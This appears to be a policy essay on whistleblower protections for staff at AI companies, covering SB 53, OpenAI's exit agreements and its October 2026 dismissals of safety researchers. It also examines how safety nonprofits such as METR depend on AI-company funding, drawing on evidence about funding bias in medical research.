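| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | In force since January 2026 |
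| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A suspected breach of any law | Much the same people, and other public bodies | In force |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act since August 2026 | An internal channel, a public authority or, in some cases, the public | In force |
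| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and contractors | A security lapse, a breach of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, Congress or someone senior in the company | Pending |

Of the four laws in force, only SB 53 was written for AI developers, and it is narrow. It defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) contrasts this threshold with the lower one in the federal bill. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents would have to rely on California's general law. SB 53 does put a heavy burden on the employer, which must give clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

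California's attorney general has a reason to want such reports. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested that claim yet, but if it is true, an employee could give him information that his subpoenas did not.

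New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly covers safety plans and incident reports. Staff in New York who suffer retaliation rely on the state's general law, listed in the table. That general law is unusual among state laws in covering dangers as well as breaches of law, but employees must normally try to alert their employer before going to a public body.

The EU directive gives the most detailed procedure. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. If nobody acts in time, the employee can go public and remain protected. The employer has to prove that any later punishment had another cause. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat a law's purpose. The EU's voluntary code of practice for advanced models goes a little further,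 because its description of a healthy safety culture includes a promise not to punish staff who tell the authorities about systemic risks.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, and as of early December there is no sign of a later vote. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but most of the party's stated plans for AI concern investigations, incident reports and chip exports.

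A different federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state protections by replacing the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of its two authors is now rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict. Anyone relying on SB 53's whistleblower section should check whether it would survive.

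### Why a belief about net impact usually falls outside the law

Suppose a member of a safety team makes three statements to the attorney general of California:

1. "The company skipped a test that its published safety framework requires."
2. "The new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and managers have ignored the results."
3. "Our research mostly makes the models easier to sell, and the world would be safer without our team."

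SB 53 probably protects the first statement, because the law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and the second, because that statement describes a specific danger. SB 53 almost certainly doesn't protect the third, and neither would the federal bill. The federal bill would protect reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law, which LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers its most important feature. But the third statement doesn't identify a danger in that sense. It describes a small effect on many future events and depends on what would have happened without the team.

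That effect can still be very large in expectation. If the employee thinks the team raises the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss is about 8 million lives, far above SB 53's threshold of 50. The law requires the danger to be specific, so the size of the expected harm doesn't help the employee qualify for protection.

Lawmakers have a fair reason for this limit. A court can determine whether a company skipped a test, but not whether a safety team does more harm than good. It would struggle even to judge whether an employee's belief about the team's impact was reasonable.

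An employee who believes their safety team should never have existed may be able to report one of the premises behind that belief. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. If a company tells the public that its monitoring keeps AI agents under control, and the team's tests show that the monitoring often fails, a member of the team can report the misleading statement. They would not be protected for also reporting their belief about the team.

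California also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities. This may protect an employee who signs a letter asking the government to slow AI down, even if they sign because they think their own company does harm. It wouldn't protect them if they revealed trade secrets, and an employer could still claim it dismissed them for another reason.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

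Before May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they risked losing vested equity, which most people would regard as pay already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. Sayidali and colleagues value the equity he risked losing at nearly $2 million, and he wrote at the time that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. The news site Vox reported on the agreements that May. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to equity and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published incorporation documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company wide powers to take equity back.

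Within a week of the first report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, even if they had refused to sign. Kokotajlo kept his equity. According to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI also apologised, dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former staff from them, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

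The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. Suppose 30 of 100 people who leave a company think it does harm, and 27 of them sign an agreement like this one. The public can then hear from only three critics, and doesn't know that the other 27 have promised to keep quiet. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real figures, so the silence of people who left before May 2024 is almost no evidence that they approved of the company's work.

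In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. It asked AI companies to make four commitments:

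- They would not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
- They would set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

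The letter refers to "risk-related concerns", which could include the view that a safety team speeds up a dangerous race. The fourth commitment is the hardest for a company to accept because an employee would decide when the other channels had failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports OpenAI's reply that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline". OpenAI did not adopt the four commitments as a package.

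### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all publicly criticised the pace or direction of AI development. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research while they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had campaigned inside the company against designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it.

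The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information published a story about a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made the model's reasoning harder to see. OpenAI started looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, of passing on the information. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate, simultaneous meetings.

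The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the story. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal on model design with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he communicated with METR but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

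Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the access for her work, and says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and says she reported it immediately.

OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR each had broken the rules more than once. OpenAI has not publicly said what the breaches were.

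All three were prominent safety advocates, which looks suspicious. But an investigation that started with a suspect at a safety nonprofit would mostly have reached people who talk to safety nonprofits, whatever OpenAI's motives. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for not publishing details, but the public reasons for the dismissals don't explain much. OpenAI said that using Signal was not the sole reason, and that it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. So the main reason may be something the public hasn't heard, or the researchers may be right. An independent investigator could settle much of this by asking whether other employees had broken the same rules and kept their jobs.

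OpenAI has faced similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really dismissed for sending the board a warning about security. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. These cases make retaliation more plausible, but nobody has proved it in any of them.

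SB 53 could cover Korbak's internal warnings about losing the ability to monitor models, if he reasonably believed that this created a specific catastrophic danger. It would not cover what he told METR, because an outside evaluator is neither a public authority nor a colleague. The federal bill has the same gap. An employee who talks to an embedded evaluator therefore depends on the company's own rules for protection, and the researchers' open letter asked OpenAI to put those rules in writing. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* called this a key early test of whether the company meant what it said about open discussion.

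On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they also asked what the three dismissed researchers had shared and whether he had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, but no reply seems to be public. The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was among the assessors OpenAI signed up in November.

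The effect on remaining staff may last longer than the dispute. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would be too frightened to tell the auditors what was going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak and Wang have an interest in saying this, but even if all three dismissals were fair, staff could easily become more cautious because they don't know exactly what to avoid.

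### Who reports fraud, and what it costs them

There is much better evidence from corporate fraud on what happens to people who speak up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

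Among the employees who spoke up and whose names became known, 82% said that their employer had dismissed them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their responsibilities. These are the employees' own accounts, and the study could not include people who knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

Money seems to have made employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards, though healthcare may differ in other ways too. The researchers found no increase in employees' share of cases after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened their job protection, but they had only a few years of data.

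That law also shows that a right to complain seldom leads to a remedy. Law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from its first three years. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage, which the Labor Department handled, and 6.5% of those that went to a hearing. Some had weak cases and others settled, but many lost because officials and judges read the law narrowly. Grassley's bill would send AI employees to the same department first, although they could go to court after 180 days.

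A law that ignores unvested equity will do little for most staff at AI companies. Suppose an AI researcher earns $300,000 a year in cash, forfeits $2.4 million of unvested equity when dismissed, and takes a year to find another job with similar cash pay. The total loss is $2.7 million. A 25% chance of winning double back pay on the salary gives an expected award of $150,000, less than 6% of the loss. If the court also restored the equity, the expected award would rise to $750,000, or 28% of the loss.

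Rewards would be hard to use for judgments of net impact. An employee can receive one under the False Claims Act because a court can establish that a fraud took place and how much money it involved. No court could establish that a safety team does more harm than good, and a payment for making the claim would attract people who didn't believe it. The federal AI bill offers no rewards.

### What the companies promise

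In a 2024 letter (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*), a group of senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers and asked whether OpenAI did so itself. That October, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which provides an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation against staff who report concerns in good faith. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

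Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. In its October 2024 safety policy, the company promised not to use such terms in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly, and to provide an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy. The first promise is more useful to someone who thinks the work does net harm, because they may have no breach to report.

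None of the large AI companies appears to publish how many reports it receives from staff, how many it upholds or what happens to the people who made them. SB 53 requires large developers to update staff who report anonymously every month and to brief their directors every quarter, so they should have this information. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports he receives.

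Readers should interpret report counts carefully, because few reports can mean either few problems or frightened staff. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with more reports than expected had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements over the next three years. This doesn't prove that reporting prevented lawsuits, but it is a good reason not to treat an unused hotline as a success.

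A reporting channel also has to reach someone who will act. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the *New York Times*, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

### Judging a policy

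| What to check | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Only breaches of law or company rules | Also risks, and opinions about the overall impact of the work |
| People | Current employees | Also former staff, contractors and job applicants |
| Recipients | Managers and the legal department | Also the board, regulators and embedded evaluators |
| Outside contact | "Follow company procedures" | A written list of whom staff may talk to, about what and on which apps |
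| Public criticism | Needs approval | Allowed if it reveals no trade secrets |
| Exit terms | Signing is a condition of keeping vested equity | No non-disparagement clause, and nothing earned is at stake |
| Dismissal after a report | The company decides and need not explain | Written reasons within a week and an independent decision |
| Remedy | Unspecified | Pay and continued vesting for a fixed period |
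| Published data | None | Number of reports, outcomes, and how many reporters still work there |

Most policies will fail the first check, because lawyers usually start from misconduct. A company could fix this with a short clause in its employment contracts:

> The company will not dismiss or demote an employee, or reduce their pay or equity, for stating in good faith that the company's or their team's work does more harm than good. They may say this to colleagues, the board or an embedded evaluator, and in public if they reveal no trade secrets. If the company dismisses them within 12 months of the statement, it will give written reasons within seven days. An arbitrator chosen by an outside body will decide whether the statement contributed to the dismissal. If it did, the employee will receive a year's pay and a further year of vesting.

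The arbitrator would have to decide only why the company dismissed the employee, not whether the team does harm. For a mid-level researcher paid $300,000 in cash and $600,000 in equity a year, the remedy would be worth about $900,000. A large AI company could easily afford that, so the remedy would deter retaliation only slightly, but employees would know before speaking up how much they could recover if they were dismissed for it.

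Managers may worry that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work will say the team does harm in order to claim protection. The company can answer such a claim with performance records from before the statement. The clause protects employees only for stating an opinion, so an employee who refuses assigned work because they think it harmful would need a separate agreement that lists the tasks they can decline.

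Subtler penalties are harder to prevent. A manager can leave a critic out of meetings or give the best projects to someone else, and an arbitrator will seldom be able to determine why. The company could publish how many people used the clause each year and how many of them had left a year later. If 10% of all staff leave in a normal year, but 8 of the 20 people who used the clause left, a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than one time in 1,000. Critics are also more likely to leave by choice, so the company should report dismissals separately and let an outsider interview those who resigned.

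## Funding that does not come from AI companies

An employee who fears losing their job for criticising an AI company can move to a nonprofit that doesn't depend on AI companies. Outside funding should make it less risky to conclude that a company, or the safety work inside it, does harm. But company money also reaches nonprofits, sometimes through several intermediaries. Judging a group's independence therefore requires tracing its income and checking what else it needs from the companies.

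### How company money reaches safety work

AI companies fund safety work most directly through salaries, which pay for all the safety work done by their own staff. They also make grants to outsiders. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million to researchers studying how to control AI smarter than people. Other grants pay for advocacy. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, which educates the public about AI and promotes safeguards, on condition that none of the money goes towards influencing elections (Anthropic, 2026). Public First Action may sincerely want the same laws as Anthropic, but it would struggle to afford a campaign against Anthropic.

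Under a contract, the company buys a particular piece of work, as Anthropic does from Accenture. A contract can also require that the funding be kept secret. OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, to write problems for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test for AI models. The agreement barred Epoch from disclosing the funding until about the time OpenAI announced a model with a record score on the test, in December 2024. Until then, readers had no reason to ask whether OpenAI's money had affected the test. Epoch later said that it should have pushed harder for transparency.

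AI companies also give free use of their models, which a donor list that counts only cash would omit. For example, MATS, a fellowship for new researchers, lists a March 2026 gift of access to OpenAI's products on its *Financial Transparency* page, with an estimated value of $120,000.

The last two routes are less visible. Company staff can donate their pay or shares, and a foundation may own shares in AI companies. In both cases, the recipient can realise that its income depends partly on the company's success, even if the donor never mentions the company.

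### Adding up the links

A rough measure of a group's dependence multiplies the share of income from each source by the fraction of that source's wealth that comes from AI companies, and adds the results. Suppose a group gets 25% of its income from company staff and 60% from a foundation with a fifth of its assets in AI companies. The other 15% comes from donors with no such links. The total is

25% × 1 + 60% × 0.2 + 15% × 0 = 37%.

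If AI companies lost half their value and every donor cut their giving in proportion to their losses, the group would lose about 18.5% of its income. The measure counts staff donations in full because both their pay and their shares come from the company.

The figure can rise without any change of policy. If the foundation's AI shares triple in value and its other assets stay the same, those shares will grow from 20% to 43% of its assets, and the group's linked share will be 51%.

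The calculation does not show how much power a single donor has, since the foundation could withdraw 60% of the group's income regardless of what shares it owns. It also treats all shareholders alike, although a foundation with a small holding in an index fund has much less financial interest in one company than an early investor. Almost every large endowment now owns some Alphabet, Microsoft or Amazon stock, so a rule against any exposure would exclude most foundations. A group could instead publish the share of its income linked to AI companies, the share from its largest donor, and the value of any free access it receives.

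### METR's money

METR has one of the stricter funding policies among AI safety groups. It accepts no payment from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?*, no donations made by the companies' employees or at their direction. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was then open to donations from company staff other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding.

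METR received its first large-scale funding in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a fundraising scheme run from TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts its share at about $17 million of the $38 million granted for a joint project with the research institute RAND. The scheme's backers include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, according to RAND (2024). In August 2026 METR announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months.

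METR names many of its supporters, including the UK's AI Security Institute, The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and donors who follow recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

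Some of these donors have links to AI companies that METR's ban on company money doesn't cover, so they may still have an interest in those companies. Anthropic has named Jane Street as an investor, so people who work there may gain if Anthropic does well. A pooled fund can also pass on money from AI company staff unless it screens its own donors. These links are much weaker than a payment from Anthropic, and no single link seems to give a donor much control over METR.

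### The grant-makers and their shares

In an online discussion, one critic reported finding financial conflicts of interest at Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but none at the Long-Term Future Fund. Public records support the first two claims. Anthropic said in May 2021 that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had led its first investment round and that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had taken part. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

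Coefficient Giving also has close personal ties to Anthropic. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy made a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 despite an earlier form of this tie. On its page about the grant, it disclosed with unusual frankness that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

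News reports in 2025 said that Moskovitz had moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. This reduces what he can gain personally. But as with employees' donation pledges, the causes that receive the money will have more to spend if Anthropic's shares rise.

These ties matter because Coefficient Giving is a large funder. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025 and several smaller grants. An organisation that receives grants this large has a reason to care what Coefficient Giving thinks of its work, even if nobody there ever mentions Anthropic.

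The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel of recommenders to assess applications, and Tallinn and other donors then decide what to give. Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind. He hoped to steer AI companies towards safety by investing in them, but told the news site Semafor in 2023 that he thought this had failed. Although he owns shares in AI companies, he has funded some of their strongest critics, whose work might make those shares less valuable. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models.

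The Long-Term Future Fund had no known stake in an AI company, but in 2023 Open Philanthropy agreed to give it two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy and stepped down as chair that year, partly to separate the two organizations. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, should disclose its funding sources.

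Such overlaps can make a group's funding look more varied than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also invested in Anthropic's 2021 round. These three funders are therefore connected, because each has a founder or main donor who invested early in Anthropic, though they may disagree about much else and some may have sold their shares since.

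Government money avoids dependence on a few donors, but governments have their own interests. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Ministers who hope AI companies will invest in the country may not welcome a report that one of those companies does net harm. Public grants can also include company money. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £15 million whose partners included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

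### How funding affects conclusions in medicine

Nobody has measured how funding affects judgments of AI safety work. Medical researchers have studied the question for decades, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. (*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the total at more than 8,000 trials.)

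| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

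A risk ratio of 1.34 means that if 60 of 100 independently funded studies reached favourable conclusions, about 80 of 100 sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for this figure as low quality and the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality. The figure for harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual measures of quality, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A reviewer who checked only how well the researchers carried out each study would therefore have missed the bias. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) describes other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames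 the question, which results it reports and how it presents them.

Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies may mainly fund trials of drugs they expect to work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Effexor's manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

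Across all the drugs in the study, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. The trials were otherwise similar in length, dosage and type of patient. Most of the difference arose because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published. The effect was smaller after 2005, when medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before starting them, though other practices changed in those years too.

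The same thing could happen in AI safety without anyone falsifying a result. Suppose a company funds 20 careful studies of its safeguards, and ten have favourable results and ten unfavourable. If the researchers publish nine of the favourable studies and four of the unfavourable ones, 69% of the published studies will be favourable. An outsider could check every published study and find no fault. A funder should therefore require grantees to register each study before it starts and list any they don't publish.

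Registration wouldn't help with questions that nobody studies. A company can pay for twenty studies of whether a safety method works and none of whether the method speeds up AI development. A funder could reveal that gap by publishing the questions it turned down as well as the ones it funded.

### The interests of groups that warn of danger

In the drug studies, researchers without company money often had no product to defend, but AI safety nonprofits do. Their donors give because they believe AI is very dangerous and the nonprofit's work helps. A nonprofit that announced that the danger was small, or that its own research made things worse, would probably lose much of its income.

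Critics make this argument about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. One critic pointed out that MIRI paid its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and its president, Nate Soares, $235,000, and argued that they would lose this income if they decided the risk was low. Defenders replied that both could earn as much elsewhere, and that people building AI stand to gain far more.

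MIRI's defenders are right that its staff have a smaller financial incentive than the founders of AI companies, who can become billionaires if their companies succeed. MIRI's staff own no shares that would rise in value if people became more frightened of AI. But a salary of $600,000 is still large enough to influence someone's judgment, and a career spent on one idea is also hard to give up.

Yudkowsky said that he had twice changed MIRI's mission sharply. In 2001 he told its main funder, who had been paying for faster progress in AI, that controlling AI might be a problem. In the early 2020s he announced that technical research would not be finished in time, and MIRI mostly turned to warning the public. The first change put his income at risk, which is good evidence that he could reach an unwelcome conclusion. However, both changes made the danger seem larger, so neither shows what would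 happen if he decided that it was small.

Evidence from medicine is another reason not to treat nonprofit money as neutral. In an analysis reported in Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results*, 85% of trials funded mainly by industry had positive outcomes, compared with 72% of those funded by nonprofits and other non-federal organisations and 50% of those funded by the government. The difference may be partly because industry's trials tended to be at a later stage, when a drug had already shown some promise.

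Independent funding does more to reduce bias in researchers' judgments of AI companies than in their judgments of their own work. A donor-funded researcher has less reason than a company employee to excuse Anthropic or OpenAI, and may have some reason to be too harsh. But both have an interest in concluding that their own projects help. Nearly all AI safety funders assume that safety work helps, or they would spend their money on something else. Replacing company grants with theirs therefore does little to correct that bias.

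### Mixed funding, longer grants and paid closure

Having several funders protects a group from losing all its income at once. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of withdrawing after an unwelcome finding. A group with one funder then has a 20% chance of losing everything, while a group with four equal funders who decide independently has only about a 3% chance of losing three-quarters or more. But if the four take advice from the same people and withdraw together, the chance of losing everything is again 20%.

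Adding outside money to company money may weaken a company's influence, though the evidence is indirect. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and about 80% of those it funded with others. Companies may choose to share the cost of trials they are less confident about, so the gap doesn't show that outside money reduced bias.

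A long, unrestricted grant lets researchers reach an unwelcome conclusion about their work without losing next year's pay. If a team decides in the second year of a five-year grant that its research does harm, it can say so and spend the remaining three years on something else. The pressure to judge the work favourably returns towards the end, when the team has to apply again. A long grant also funds a harmful project for longer if nobody notices the harm. An outside review in the third year would reduce that risk.

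Paying people to close a project deals with the financial interest more directly. Suppose a researcher earns $250,000 a year and would need six months to find a similar job, so closing the project would cost them $125,000. Six months' severance pay would cancel that loss, but a full year's pay would leave them $125,000 better off and might tempt them to condemn a useful project they had grown tired of. The payment should roughly match the expected loss and be the same whether the project ends because it did harm, failed or finished its task.

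Severance pay helps only people who already suspect that the work is harmful. A donor once tried something similar with a one-off gift of cryptocurrency to Yudkowsky, who understood that it was partly meant to give him enough savings to speak freely or change his mind. The gift didn't depend on what he concluded, which is the right design, but nobody can tell what he would have concluded without it.

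A funder could also test its assumption that safety work is beneficial, which none of these arrangements makes it do, by reserving a small part of its budget for people who think the work does net harm. Two percent of the $30 million committed to FAR.AI, for example, would be $600,000, enough to employ two or three researchers for a year. Someone outside the funder should choose these critics and pay them a fixed fee regardless of what they find, because critics whose pay depended on finding harm would soon have the opposite bias.

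### What independence costs

METR raised $71 million in six months, which is a lot for a nonprofit, but Anthropic had about 1,800 times as much in cash and short-term investments in June. METR's ban on staff donations also costs it potential funding. Anthropic's employees and the company's matching scheme may give away about $76 billion in total, and 0.1% of that would exceed the $71 million METR raised.

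Barnes wrote in the earlier fundraising post that METR competed with AI companies for the same researchers and depended partly on donations to recruit them. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports her saying that METR was still struggling to hire enough people, despite the extra money. An advertised salary of up to $450,000 for senior researchers is generous for a nonprofit, but mid-level staff at the large AI companies can earn about twice that, mostly in shares.

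Evaluators need steady income as well as large one-off gifts. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for their work and said they needed a viable business model. The obvious customers are the AI companies, so evaluators that refuse their money have to keep returning to donors.

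Donors also can't buy access to a model that a company hasn't released. Even METR's free computing comes from the companies it assesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between companies and evaluators as lopsided.

METR's pilot study of four companies in early 2026 shows how dependence on AI companies can affect a report even when they don't fund it. METR let any company withdraw without public notice until the company approved the use of its private information. It also challenged relatively few redactions, partly to protect its working relationships. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider especially relevant to its main assessment. These decisions were reasonable, and METR disclosed them, but readers can't check how it made them.

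In the study, METR also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This matters for judging net impact because a comparison of their safeguards would be some of the best evidence on whether a company that took Anthropic's place would be less careful. METR had unusually good information on the question but a strong reason not to publish a ranking.

Independent groups also lose touch with what happens inside the companies. They can hire people who recently left, as METR did with Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from Google DeepMind, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. Former employees know which records to ask for and which explanations to doubt. They also have friends at their old companies and sometimes own shares in them. Barnes, who once worked at OpenAI, sold all her equity in the company to reduce any real or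 apparent conflict with METR's work, and other evaluators could require their employees to do the same.

How much a researcher loses by refusing company money and access depends on the research question. Nobody can test a company's monitoring of its own AI agents without the company's help, so an evaluator doing that has to accept some dependence. Someone studying whether Anthropic's releases make its competitors hurry can use launch dates, published safety reports, lobbying records and interviews with former employees, and so loses much less by refusing both.
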